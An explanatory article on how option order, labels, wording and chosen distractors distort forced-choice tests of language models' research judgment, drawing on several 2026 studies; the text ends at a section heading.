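# Option order, wording and supplied alternatives in forced-choice tests of AI research judgment

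## What a forced-choice research probe measures and what can distort it

A forced-choice research probe gives a language model a research situation and a fixed set of possible next steps, and requires it to pick one. Evaluators use such probes to study research judgment in AI systems, the ability to decide what is worth doing next before the outcome is known. Much of the literature calls this ability research taste, but definitions vary in breadth. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) limits it to judging which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes picking interesting problems and interpreting results, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) adds choosing what to read. A probe samples a small part of any of these because it covers one decision point, the moment in a project when someone chooses the next research step.

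Interest in that moment has grown because AI agents, models that run code and carry out long tasks with little supervision, have become good at the work around it. Training a model to test an idea can take days of processor time, and an agent can propose far more ideas than it can test. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, argue that progress then depends on how the agent divides a fixed budget among its candidates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, lists research taste and judgment as an area where people have an advantage for now. Jaffe and Sherburn treat experimental taste as a multiplier on computing power, so a researcher who reaches the same score with half the compute has twice the taste. When they put their measured trend into one existing forecast, assuming that it continues and carries over to frontier research, the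 forecast's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to study judgment separately from execution. In each of its two "shadow evaluations", an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 of model usage and further credits for processors. The unpublished paper's own authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers. The weakness was in the agents' decisions. They proposed directions close to the authors' own, then discarded them based on small or synthetic datasets. This is thin evidence, because there were only two papers and the graders knew that an agent had written them. A newer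 model also does well on a narrower task. In TasteVal, where the problem and the measure of success are fixed and a separate agent does all the coding, Claude Opus 5.5 needed on average less than half the compute of the best human expert.

Each shadow evaluation also takes days of work from experts in the exact question, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. A probe reduces the answer to a letter that a program can mark. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, put 502 questions to 14 models, twice each, and anyone can put the same questions to later models. Free proposals are harder to score, because someone has to decide how good each one is. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) avoids this judgment by measuring how similar a model's proposed decision is to the one the researchers made, but this penalizes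 good ideas that the researchers did not have. Foster and colleagues preferred comparisons for another reason. In early trials, language models were unreliable at forecasting the actual result of an experiment, so the team asked them to rank candidates instead.

### One probe from start to finish

The following probe is invented, but real ones have the same parts.

> Research goal: train a small language model to detect false statements in summaries of medical papers.
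>
> Results so far: training on 20,000 summaries with machine-written errors raised accuracy on similar summaries from 61% to 88%. On 200 summaries with errors made by people, accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%.
>
> Which step should this project take next?
>
> A. Collect 2,000 summaries that contain errors made by people, and train the detector on them.
>
> B. Sort the errors that the detector missed in the 200 summaries by type, and compare them with the errors in the training data.
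>
> Reply with one letter, A or B.

If the team behind this project did the sorting, the evaluator makes B the reference option, the one that counts as the expert's, the authors' or the best-performing choice. A is the distractor. If the model replies "B", a program looks up which step that letter stood for, and the evaluator records a match.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) uses nearly this layout, with 80 pairs drawn from 19 machine-learning papers. For each pair, the model sees a research goal, the hypotheses already tested with their key results, and two future directions. It reasons step by step and ends with a letter. Pan and colleagues replace the summary of results with a transcript of what an agent had done up to the decision point, state that exactly one candidate is better, and ask for a single line containing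 the letter. An evaluator with access to a running agent can also question a forked copy, which is restored to the same state and doesn't remember being asked before.

Scores can also be distorted when a model's answer letter can't be read. Pan and colleagues tested 14 models, and one of them, Grok 4.20 Reasoning, gave no readable answer in 459 of 1,004 presentations. They counted each of these as an error, so the model's score of 15.7% reflects both poor choices and failures to follow the format.

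A single answer is weak evidence, since a model that ignores the text will match the reference option half the time. Trehan and Chopra therefore ask each question twice, reversing the options the second time. They count a pair of answers as author alignment if the model picks the reference option both times, stable divergence if it picks the distractor both times, and an unstable choice if it switches from one to the other. Random guessing would produce 25% author alignment, 25% stable divergence and 50% unstable choices. The eight models they tested ranged from 45.0% to 67.5% on author alignment, from 15.0% to 36.2% on stable divergence and from 12.5% to 28.7% on unstable choices.

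### What else can decide the letter

A model with a position bias tends to pick an option because of where it stands in the list. If the model favors the last place, it answers "B" on the invented probe and scores a match. If the options are then reversed, so that sorting the errors becomes A and collecting summaries becomes B, the model still answers "B" and so chooses the other research step without any new information. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports effects of this kind with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Reversing a pair changed the probability that a model gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points.

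The reversal cannot show whether the model favors the second position, because the second option was also labeled B. The model may instead have a label bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its letter or number, whatever its position. To separate the two, the evaluator can restore the original order and swap only the letters, so that "B. Collect 2,000 summaries" stands above "A. Sort the errors". A model that favors the last position now answers "A", and a model that favors the letter B answers "B". Trehan and Chopra, and Pan and colleagues, always label the first option A, so their reversals show the combined effect of position and letter but cannot separate them.

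Wording can also decide the answer. A framing cue is wording in an option or the question that shifts the choice without changing the research proposed. For example, option B might read "Diagnose the root cause of the failure before spending money on more data," which proposes the same step but adds an argument for it. Asking which step will raise accuracy soonest would favor option A instead.

Pan and colleagues tested how often four judge models could pick the better of two candidates when shown only the candidates, with no task and no history. On one group of engineering questions, before any filtering, the judges picked the candidate with the better recorded outcome between 76% and 86% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from ordinary good sense. One question that they discarded compared a general-purpose program with one that hard-coded three known answers and returned nothing for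 every other problem. A competent engineer needs no context to reject the second, so the question does not measure how well a model understands the state of a particular project. Cues outside the options can also affect the choice. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the motivating question printed above it, despite a rubric that warned against this. Without that question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

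The last influence is the choice of alternatives, which evaluators may take from other papers or from the records of past agent runs. If option A were "Repeat the same training with a different random seed", nearly any model would prefer the sorting. If it were "Test whether a larger detector closes the gap", even experts might disagree. The model's score would differ between the two cases even though its judgment was the same. A model may also favor a step that nobody listed, such as checking whether the 200 test summaries carry the right labels, and then its answer shows only which of the two options it considers less bad. Trehan and Chopra gave some of their pairs to ten people and allowed them to abstain, an option the models did not have. The participants abstained in 13 of 108 responses, most often because the options did not make sense to them.

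All four influences are systematic, meaning that each moves the answer in a particular direction and does so again when the question is repeated in the same way. Answers can also vary randomly when the prompt is identical, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always produce its most probable next word. Trehan and Chopra ran a pilot with 35 three-option questions, each asked three times. The share of questions on which a model gave the same answer all three times ranged from 45.7% for Llama 4 Maverick to 91.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

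With one answer per order, random variation can look like position bias. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the model picks the sorting step when it stands first, and *p*₂ the probability when it stands second. If the answers are independent, the chance of an unstable choice is

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁).

A model that picks the sorting step 70% of the time, whether it is listed first or last, has no position bias but still produces an unstable choice in 42% of cases. A model that chooses only by position, taking the last option 70% of the time (*p*₁ = 0.3, *p*₂ = 0.7), does so in 58%. With only a few dozen questions, these rates are hard to tell apart. Ten answers in each order would separate the models much better, since the first would pick the sorting step about seven times in both orders and the second about three times in one order and seven in the other. Trehan and Chopra collected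 one answer per order in their main test, so an unknown share of their unstable choices is noise.

### Three claims that people rest on a score

People use scores from these probes to support three claims: that the model agrees with experts, that it picks the option that would work, and that it would have taken the step itself. The distortions weaken some of these claims more than others.

Agreement with experts, the most modest of the three, is the rate at which a model picks the option the experts preferred. An option's position and label can raise or lower that rate. In Trehan and Chopra's pilot, the experts' option came first in 57 of 105 presentations, so a model that tended to choose the first option would have looked like a better judge of research than it was. Balancing the order removes that advantage but not framing cues, such as a more specific or more confident description of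 the experts' option. A model that follows such a cue will agree with experts for the wrong reason. The supplied alternatives determine how hard the choice is. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers agreed with the resulting labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. These were fairly clear-cut cases, so agreement on close calls would probably be lower.

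Testing whether a model picks what would work requires outcomes rather than expert preference, because experts may not prefer the option that works best. Trehan and Chopra say that a distractor in their set could be the better direction. Foster and colleagues took outcomes from 1,000 pairs of candidate solutions in finished agent runs, counting as correct the one that led to the higher test score, either directly or through later versions built on it. Wording is the most serious threat to such a test, because whoever writes the options may already know the outcome and reveal it in the text. The alternatives matter too, because outcomes rank only the steps that somebody tried and carried out well enough for a fair comparison. Pan and colleagues dropped one question in which the evidence at the decision point favored a method that later lost only because it ran out of time. Once the orders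 are balanced, position and label bias mostly add errors. Pan and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it is right in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% and always picking the same position scores zero. The best model they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 59.7%.

The most ambitious claim is that the model would have taken the step itself. Supplying the alternatives undermines this claim, because a model may recognize the value of sorting the errors when it reads the suggestion but never think of it unprompted. Balancing the option order, exchanging the letters and using neutral wording do not solve this problem. Evidence has to come from tests in which the model proposes next steps with no options shown. Anthropic ran such a test on 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had taken a detour. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next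 step, and a second model, which could see how the session ended, compared the proposal with the human's choice. Claude Mythos Preview's proposal won 64% of the time, against 51% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had picked moments at which the human choice left room for improvement, so the figures are better suited to comparing models with each other than with people.

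## Choosing the reference option and the alternatives

Evaluators usually take the options for a forced-choice research probe from papers, a model's proposals, finished experiments or a set of rules, and they seldom invent both themselves. The source determines what a match with the reference option is evidence of. Trehan and Chopra, Baig and colleagues, and Foster and colleagues each used a different source. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used rules to build its benchmark, RD-Bench.

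| Set | Size | Options | What makes one the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trehan and Chopra | 80 pairs | Future work stated in machine-learning papers | The paper's own authors recommended it |
| Baig and colleagues | 92 pairs | Proposals by Claude Opus 4.6 | A confident researcher scored it at least two points higher |
| Foster and colleagues | 1,000 pairs | Programs that an agent wrote and ran | It led to the higher test score |
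| Zeng and colleagues | 2,000 cases | Short lists of labels or actions | A written rule selects it |

### What each source makes the score mean

In Trehan and Chopra's set, the distractor comes from a different paper, so nobody had compared the two directions before the test. A match shows only that the model chose the direction the paper's authors wrote down, which is why Trehan and Chopra report author alignment and not accuracy. Building items from papers takes little work, because one document supplies the goal, the results and the next steps. An evaluator can also choose papers that appeared after a model's training data ends. Trehan and Chopra started from 41 papers dated December 2025 to February 2026 for that reason, though they cannot rule out that some models were trained on them.

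Baig and colleagues had people judge both the reference option and the alternative. They worked backward from 93 human-written proposals to the questions that might have motivated them, settled on 45 questions, and kept three of Claude Opus 4.6's proposals for each. Four researchers scored every proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Because one model wrote all the proposals in the same format, authorship doesn't reveal which option is the reference.

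Choosing a reference option is difficult because researchers disagree. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of researchers outside the discussion pair 53% of the time, close to chance. For judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%. Requiring a gap of two points raised it to 83%, but on only 18 comparisons. Averaging the partners' earlier scores gave just 57%, so discussion did more than pool two opinions. A model classified 129 of the disagreements and attributed 17% to misreading and 9% to ignorance of earlier work, both of which discussion can correct. It attributed another 23% to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% to different weights on importance, tractability and novelty, so labels of this kind always partly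 reflect the labeler's own outlook.

The 77% agreement on the final set is less reliable than it looks. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals address different questions, and often no single outside researcher had scored both, so the team compared one outside score for each. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. Four proposals each appeared in 21 to 40 of the original 166 pairs, before the team capped every proposal at ten appearances. Without those four, 52 pairs remain, agreement is about 70%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores well below its 56% on the full set. An evaluator who reuses a proposal in many pairs has fewer independent questions than pairs.

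When solutions have been executed, the reference option can be chosen by measured result instead of opinion. Foster and colleagues went through old runs of AIRA-dojo, an agent that improves a program by writing modified versions and testing them. They paired versions that started from the same program and discarded pairs whose normalized scores differed by less than 0.01, because random variation between runs could produce a difference that small. The label also counts the scores of later versions, so a version that starts badly but can be improved still gets credit.

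That label is biased, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent always extended the program with the best validation score so far. If version A first scores 0.70 and version B scores 0.65, the agent may build on A twenty times and never return to B. A then becomes the reference option, though nobody knows how much B could have improved. A match therefore means that the model picked the option that did better under this agent's search method.

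Outcome labels may also be hard to predict from the information a model is given. Three leading models, each reading only the plans, code and history, picked the reference option in 64.7% to 67.4% of pairs. When GPT-5 could draw on small pilot experiments, its accuracy rose to 78.5% with five minutes of computing and 84.0% with four hours. Some of the text-only errors therefore reflect missing information, and an evaluator should not count all of them as poor judgment.

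Rules can supply labels without experts or experiments, as they do in RD-Bench, which has ten types of decision with 200 cases of each. Some cases require the model to say whether the evidence suffices, others whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon a direction, and others which of four actions should come next. A program writes the project description and applies the rule that determines the label. A match therefore shows agreement with the rule, which the results suggest is quite different from good judgment. A small model that Zeng and colleagues trained on such cases reached 89.4% in a research field that it had not trained on. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general model without that training, reached 36.4% with the same information, where random guessing would average about 30%. Either DeepSeek reasons badly about research or the rules contain conventions that a reader could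 not infer. A side check on 60 cases from an earlier version doesn't settle which, since an independent model that answered without seeing the labels matched the rule in 15 cases (25%), against 23% expected at random. Until experts are shown to agree with the rules, a high score is best taken as evidence that a model has learned the rules.

### From a paper to a distractor

A borrowed distractor must differ from the authors' plans but still make sense for their project. Trehan and Chopra first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check that a paper states its future work explicitly. The model then extracted the goal, the tested hypotheses with their results, and each recommendation, and rewrote the recommendations in a uniform style. The search for distractors had four steps.

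1. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, processed an excerpt of each paper. For each target paper, the future work of the five most similar papers became the candidates.
2. A length filter kept a candidate only if it had between 0.75 and 1.25 times as many words as the reference option. For a reference of 20 words, that means 15 to 25.
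3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the candidate was distinct, meaning that it did not overlap with any of the authors' own directions even in other words, and whether it was plausible, meaning relevant, compatible with the project's methods and not an obvious step backward.
4. Trehan and Chopra reviewed the questions by hand and dropped every paper with fewer than two valid distractors. Of the 41 papers, 19 survived, giving 80 pairs.

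The invented project on false statements in medical summaries illustrates the third step. Its reference option was to sort the missed errors by type. "Group the detector's failures into categories" would fail on distinctness. "Train on 5,000 machine-written errors instead of 20,000" would fail on plausibility. "Test the detector on summaries of court rulings" could pass both. A real pair from the set concerns agents that search biomedical papers. The researchers wanted to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as following citations, and the distractor was to let experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions. Both options are sensible, so the pair requires a choice.

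In the third step, however, the judge receives only the research goal, the authors' directions and the candidate, even though its instructions mention the paper's current state. Without the results, it cannot detect that a candidate repeats a finished experiment or that the findings already count against it. The manual review has to catch these cases, and Trehan and Chopra describe that review as limited. The judge also does not assess the reference option, although authors can recommend vague or minor work too.

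A single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also did the extraction, the rewriting and the judging. If it tends to find a certain kind of project reasonable, that preference can affect the summary of the paper, the phrasing of the options and the choice of distractors, and no second model would catch it. Trehan and Chopra name this as a limitation and recommend using several judge models along with expert ratings. There is no sign that the model gained an advantage as a test-taker. In their earlier three-option pilot, it picked the authors' direction in 34.3% of questions, which was about chance and the lowest rate of nine models. The more likely harm is to the question set, which may leave out distractors that experts would have found tempting but the model dismissed.

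### Finding the reference option by a shortcut

A direction from another paper was written for another project, so it usually fits the context less closely than the authors' own. Trehan and Chopra tested for this by using embeddings to measure how similar each option was to the research context. The authors' option was closer in 64 of the 80 pairs. A rule that always picks the closer option would therefore score 80% in both orders, since it ignores position, and it requires no knowledge of research. None of the eight models did as well.

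In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' option is closer to the context than the distractor, so a rule that always picks the closer option would be right four times out of five. Trehan and Chopra consider similarity an unreliable guide because the average gap is small (0.48 for the authors' option and 0.40 for the distractor), but such a rule only needs the gap to be consistent. The eight models tested do not seem to have used this shortcut much. Stable divergence occurred in 130 of 512 cases (25%) when the authors' option was closer, and in 39 of 128 cases (30%) in the other 16 pairs. Models that followed similarity would have shown a far bigger difference. A model trained on pairs of this kind might still learn the rule, so a safer set would have the distractor closer to the context in about half the pairs.

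A model can sometimes pick the reference option using shortcuts in the options themselves. An evaluator can test for this by hiding everything else. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the choices alone, then tested it on questions from well-known general benchmarks that it had not trained on. It was right 83% of the time on TruthfulQA v2, which has two choices per question, and 39% of the time on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four choices, where guessing would give 25%.

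In their tests, the trained model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four choices to ten, using wrong answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The model scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written the questions and all the choices. Model-written alternatives evidently differ from correct answers in ways that another model can learn. Filtering also helps less than results from prompted models suggest. GoldenSwag is a subset of the benchmark HellaSwag that its makers selected to reduce this problem. Prompted models do find it harder without the question, but the trained model scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

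These figures measure how much information about the answer the choices contain, not how much of it any tested model uses. Without special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the choices alone, and a model that can see the question may not use clues in the choices at all. A low score doesn't prove that a set is free of such clues, because a better classifier might find some that the first one missed. Sets of 80 or 92 pairs are too small to train a classifier on, so evaluators of research probes have to prompt several strong models with the options alone, as Pan and colleagues did with their engineering questions.

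RD-Bench is large enough to train a model to test whether the options give away the answer. Zeng and colleagues trained a second copy of their small model on the research question and the options, without the state of the project. It scored 27.8%, about the level of guessing, so the options reveal almost nothing about the correct answer. The answer can also leak outside the options. A field in the benchmark's data files, named for the stage of the research, matched the correct answer in all 200 cases of one decision type, so the team had to keep it out of the prompt.

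A test that models can answer without the context is not always defective. Baig and colleagues removed the motivating questions and found that the average accuracy of five models on the 74 pairs from different questions did not change. Each proposal describes its own problem, and under the rubric the labels were not meant to depend on the motivating questions. In a probe about the next step of a particular project, the labels are meant to depend on the context, so a good score from the options alone means that the probe measures something other than what was intended.

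An evaluator needs both kinds of test. In Trehan and Chopra's set, real authors recommended both options and the same model rewrote them, so the options alone may reveal little. The similarity rule still scores 80% because it uses the fit between option and context, which can't be measured when the context is hidden.

### When neither option is right

A fixed set of options may leave out the best step, and its distractor may be better than its reference option. One of Trehan and Chopra's pairs concerns a scientific assistant made of several agents, which sends tasks to the right agent 90% of the time. The reference option was the authors' proposal, more flexible software for coordinating the agents. The distractor was to find better ways to keep agents on course through long, repetitive tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the distractor, arguing that 90% accuracy per step leaves only about a 35%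 chance of completing ten steps without an error. The evaluation counts this choice as a departure from the authors, even though the argument for it is respectable.

People also disagree with the reference option. In the human pilot, a majority preferred the distractor on 8 of 23 pairs and the reference option on 12, with three ties. On one pair, all five people who chose an option picked the distractor. The participants had a median of three years' experience in machine learning, so their majority isn't an expert judgment, but it is a reason to recheck those pairs. The three pairs in the full set on which all eight models picked the distractor in both orders should be rechecked too. Before counting such answers as errors, an evaluator should ask experts whether the reference option is the better choice.

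An option to abstain would let a model reject both options. Participants in the pilot abstained 13 times (12% of all responses): six times because the options did not make sense, four because the context was unclear or insufficient, two for lack of expertise and one for another reason. Ten of these abstentions were therefore complaints about the question, and they affected 10 of the 23 pairs. A forced choice would lose this useful information. The complaints did not explain the disagreement with the authors, however, since participants chose the authors' direction 58.2% of the time on the 13 pairs without complaints, compared with 61.1% overall.

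One reason not to offer "neither" as an option is that people differ in how readily they abstain. One participant accounted for seven of the 13 abstentions, and five of the ten never abstained. If models differ in the same way, the score will partly measure caution. Adding "neither" as a third equally likely reply also lowers the rate of author alignment from random guessing from 25% to 1/9, or 11%, so results with and without it are not comparable.

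It is better to keep the forced choice and then ask separately whether either option is worth doing and, if not, what is wrong with them. This keeps the main score comparable, and the complaints show which pairs need repair. Baig and colleagues used a milder form of abstention. The researchers in their study could mark two proposals as roughly equal, and the models reported a probability, with half credit for exactly 0.5. This lets a model express indifference, but 0.5 does not show whether it finds both proposals good or both bad.

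### Where models put the correct answer

Models that write whole questions tend to put the correct answer in some positions more often than others. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write four-option questions on school subjects and news articles, and five models that accept images write questions about pictures. On the school subjects, Llama 3.1 8B put the correct answer first in 47.9% of questions and Gemini 3 Pro in 13.4%, compared with 25% for an even spread. On those same subjects, Llama models favored A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended toward B, and Gemini models used B and C most. Nearly all of the models underused D.

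Leaving out the letters made the problem worse. When the models listed four unlabeled answers, nine of the ten put the correct one first more often than they had with letters. DeepSeek-Reasoner did so 55.2% of the time, up from 28.5%.

The skew raises the score of any test-taker that favors the same option. A model that always answers A would score about 48% on the questions from Llama 3.1 8B, and one that always answers D would score below chance.

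Asking the writer to balance the answers helps, but not reliably. When told to spread the correct answers about evenly, some reasoning models came close, while smaller models still struggled. Even equal totals would not be enough, because placement can depend on the question's subject. For example, most of the models clearly tended to put the correct answer first in mathematics. Tang and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity at the end of the question, before any option existed. The classifiers predicted the position of the correct answer better than chance, even when the models were told to balance the answers.

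The evaluator should therefore treat the writer's order as arbitrary and have a program assign the positions afterward, as Zeng and colleagues did by randomizing the order of the candidates in every case. The program has to record where it put each option so that it can match each answer letter to its option. It should also flag options that refer to one another, such as "do A first" or "both of the above", because reordering changes their meaning or makes them nonsensical.

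## Wording the question and the options

After a program assigns the options' positions, the evaluator still has to word the options and the question. A framing cue in one option makes it more or less attractive than the other. A cue in the question, such as the role assigned to the model or the person whose preference the question asks about, applies equally to both options but can change what counts as a good answer.

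### One research step in three wordings

Option A of the invented probe on medical summaries proposed collecting more training data. These three versions propose the same work:

> Plain: Collect 2,000 summaries that contain errors made by people, and train the detector on them.
>
> Promoted: Close the gap on real-world errors by training the detector on a high-quality set of 2,000 summaries that contain errors made by people.
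>
> Hedged: It may be worth collecting 2,000 summaries that contain errors made by people, and perhaps training the detector on them, although this would take time.

The promoted version adds a benefit nobody can know in advance ("close the gap"), a vague compliment ("high-quality") and a fashionable term ("real-world"). It also echoes the results above the options, which show a gap between the two kinds of errors. The hedged version adds doubt and mentions a drawback that also applies to the other two versions. The length also changes, from 15 words to 23 and 25.

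Specificity is harder to classify. "Collect 2,500 summaries that contain errors made by people, and keep 500 of them for testing" may sound more convincing than the plain version, but it proposes different research. A useful test is whether two competent people, each given one wording, would do the same work at the same cost. If they wouldn't, the difference is part of the proposal and the model should take it into account.

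Even a careful rewrite can leave cues in the options. Trehan and Chopra standardized theirs by prompting a model to describe each proposed action in one sentence, adding nothing and replacing named methods and datasets with general descriptions. They also told it to keep the original phrasing where possible. In their pair about agents that search biomedical papers, the authors' option still gives two concrete examples of the tools it proposes. The distractor gives no examples but ends by claiming greater reliability and a closer fit with scientific practice. Either feature could lead a model to choose that option for reasons unrelated to the research.

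### How far confident language moves a model

The clearest evidence on confident wording comes from whole papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 submissions to a machine-learning conference, with instructions to preserve the claims, evidence, length and structure. Six models reviewed every version separately. Depending on the model, the confident version received the higher score between 1.3 and 7.0 times as often as the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference, scoring the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%, with ties on the rest. At the team's acceptance threshold, Sonnet would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers, and only the hedged version of 2.8%.

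Hedging seems to affect scores more than confident wording does. All six models scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. This comparison is uneven because the hedged versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, while the confident versions had less than twice as many boosters (words such as "clearly" that stress certainty). But in a further test, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models tested, while removing the boosters significantly changed the scores from only one. Stray hedges are therefore the first thing to look for when two options come from different writers.

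Research ideas are somewhat like the options in a probe. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 600 ideas to be wordier, grander, more confident, more insistent on their novelty or more focused on applications. Models then scored each version. Ranking the styled versions instead of the plain ones changed 4.6% of the places in the top five and 15.9% of those in the top 30, though some of that change presumably comes from random variation in the scores. Style affected ratings of clarity most and feasibility next. The effect on feasibility is a concern for probes because feasibility is a common reason to prefer one next step over another. Asking the models to consider the influence of style before scoring did not make their scores more stable.

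Two systems built to compare research ideas were less sensitive to wording and other surface features. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), the trained models' accuracy hardly changed when Gemini 2.5 Pro reworded the winning idea of each pair. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) splits existing pairs by whether a surface feature, such as more complex mathematics, favors the winner or the loser. Accuracy differed only slightly between the two groups.

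These results fit together if tone matters more than rewording, since a careful restatement changes the words but leaves the text about as appealing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found the same contrast within their experiment. When they varied the range of vocabulary and sentence structure to resemble native or non-native English, without adding errors, none of the six models showed a significant preference.

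There is less evidence on option length. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that making options much longer did not consistently reduce accuracy the way adding more options did. That result concerns the total amount of text, not whether a long option has an advantage over a short one beside it. Matching the lengths of the options is still an easy precaution.

### What shopping experiments add

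The largest experiments on cues in forced choices come from online shopping. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent sees them. Agents running on 17 models each had two product pages open and had to put one product in the cart. The team first removed products whose titles already contained promotional phrases, then inserted a line such as "This product is a best seller!" under one of the two titles.

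The inserted line had more influence when the products were more alike. For GPT-5, it raised the chance of choosing the promoted product by 13.4 percentage points in ordinary pairs, 21.7 points when the ratings were equal, and 53.3 points when ratings and prices were both equal. The choices of thirty people who saw the ordinary pairs shifted by 9.9 points. If research choices work in a similar way, wording will most distort close calls, which are often what an evaluator most wants to study.

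The sizes of these effects do not transfer to research probes. A recommendation from a product-testing site is evidence about quality, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes the price, so a sensible shopper might respond to either. A framing cue in a research option gives no comparable reason to choose it. Research directions also have no prices or ratings that researchers could equalize, as they can with products. Cherep and colleagues warn that their findings may differ in other domains.

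A small effect does not always indicate good judgment. The promotional lines had little effect on GPT-4.1 Nano's choices, but only because it nearly always chose the product it had viewed first.

### Changing the question changes the task

ABxLab also shows how strongly an instruction can redirect a choice. The promotional lines had almost no effect when the prompt said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, but the agents followed the lines almost every time when it said that the user valued such recommendations highly. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), describing a purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate of choosing the premium product by 248%. Some of this is reasonable, since a treat is a reason to spend more. A cue in the question is a flaw only when it changes the criterion and the evaluator didn't intend that change.

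Trehan and Chopra tested four changes to their question. They reran only the 169 stable divergences from their main test.

| Change to the question | Distractor in both orders again | Became unstable | Moved to the authors' option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the role of AI research assistant | 73.4% | 21.3% | 5.3% |
| Remove the research goal | 66.9% | 26.0% | 7.1% |
| Ask which option is the better next move | 80.5% | 17.8% | 1.8% |
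| Ask which option the researchers would choose | 72.6% | 20.4% | 7.0% |

The last row covers 157 cases, because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available. In every row, most of the choices that changed became unstable instead of moving to the authors' option. Trehan and Chopra infer that prompt wording affects how consistently a model chooses more than it affects which direction the model prefers.

Asking what the researchers would choose did change some models' answers. GPT-5.2 Pro switched to the authors' option in 5 of 24 cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 3 of 21. One of Claude's switches was on the pair about the scientific assistant, where it had first objected that routing errors add up. When asked to predict the researchers' choice, it looked for a weakness they had reported, found an agent with 75% routing accuracy, and chose the authors' plan to improve the coordinating software. Both choices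 are sensible, since the model was answering a different question each time.

Because the rerun varied only the divergent cases, random variation could produce much of the table. Suppose a model picks the distractor 90% of the time in each order, independently. If an evaluator repeated the question with the same wording, the model would pick the distractor in both orders 81% of the time, give an unstable choice 18% of the time and pick the authors' option in both orders 1% of the time. Those figures almost match the row for "the better next move", so that change may have had no effect. An evaluator would need to repeat the original prompt to find out.

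The rerun also could not detect losses, because Trehan and Chopra did not rerun the 296 matches that the seven models in that test had started with. Asking what the researchers would choose turned 11 divergences into matches with the authors. If it also turned 11 of the 296 matches, less than 4%, into divergences, there would be no net gain. A fair test would put every wording, including the original, to all 80 pairs.

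Baig and colleagues tested their whole set with the motivating question shown and with it hidden. On the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question, hiding it raised the average score of five models by 17 points. The models averaged 29% with the question shown, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and 47% without it. The question had therefore led them toward the wrong proposal, and removing it brought them up only to about chance.

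The models' written justifications suggest why. A classifier attributed 42% of the justifications on these pairs to how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% on pairs from different questions. But the gain is only about three pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the five models, did worse without the question.

On the pairs from different questions, hiding the questions left the average unchanged, but individual models' scores moved in opposite directions. Claude Fable 5 fell from 69% to 61%, while Claude Opus 5 rose from 52% to 59%. Evaluators should therefore report each model separately.

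The prompt should keep any information that the reference option depends on, which sometimes includes the goal. The best next step for a project depends on what the project is for, and removing the goal unsettled more choices than any other change in Trehan and Chopra's test.

Baig and colleagues varied whose judgment the prompt asks for. Their standard prompt tells the model to predict the judgment of one particular researcher, identified by a code such as R1, and not to give its own opinion. The alternative asks for the model's own judgment under the same criteria. Neither wording was better overall. With the alternative prompt, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%, and Claude Fable 5's stayed at 60%.

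The two prompts measure different abilities, so the evaluator should choose between them before seeing any results, based on the claim the score will support. Asking for a named person's ratings can also lead the model to use shortcuts. When the prompt included examples of past ratings, one model reasoned that R1 tended to mark down projects that relied on synthetic data. That may be a good way to predict R1's ratings, but it shows little about whether the model can judge research.

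### Adding an inferior option

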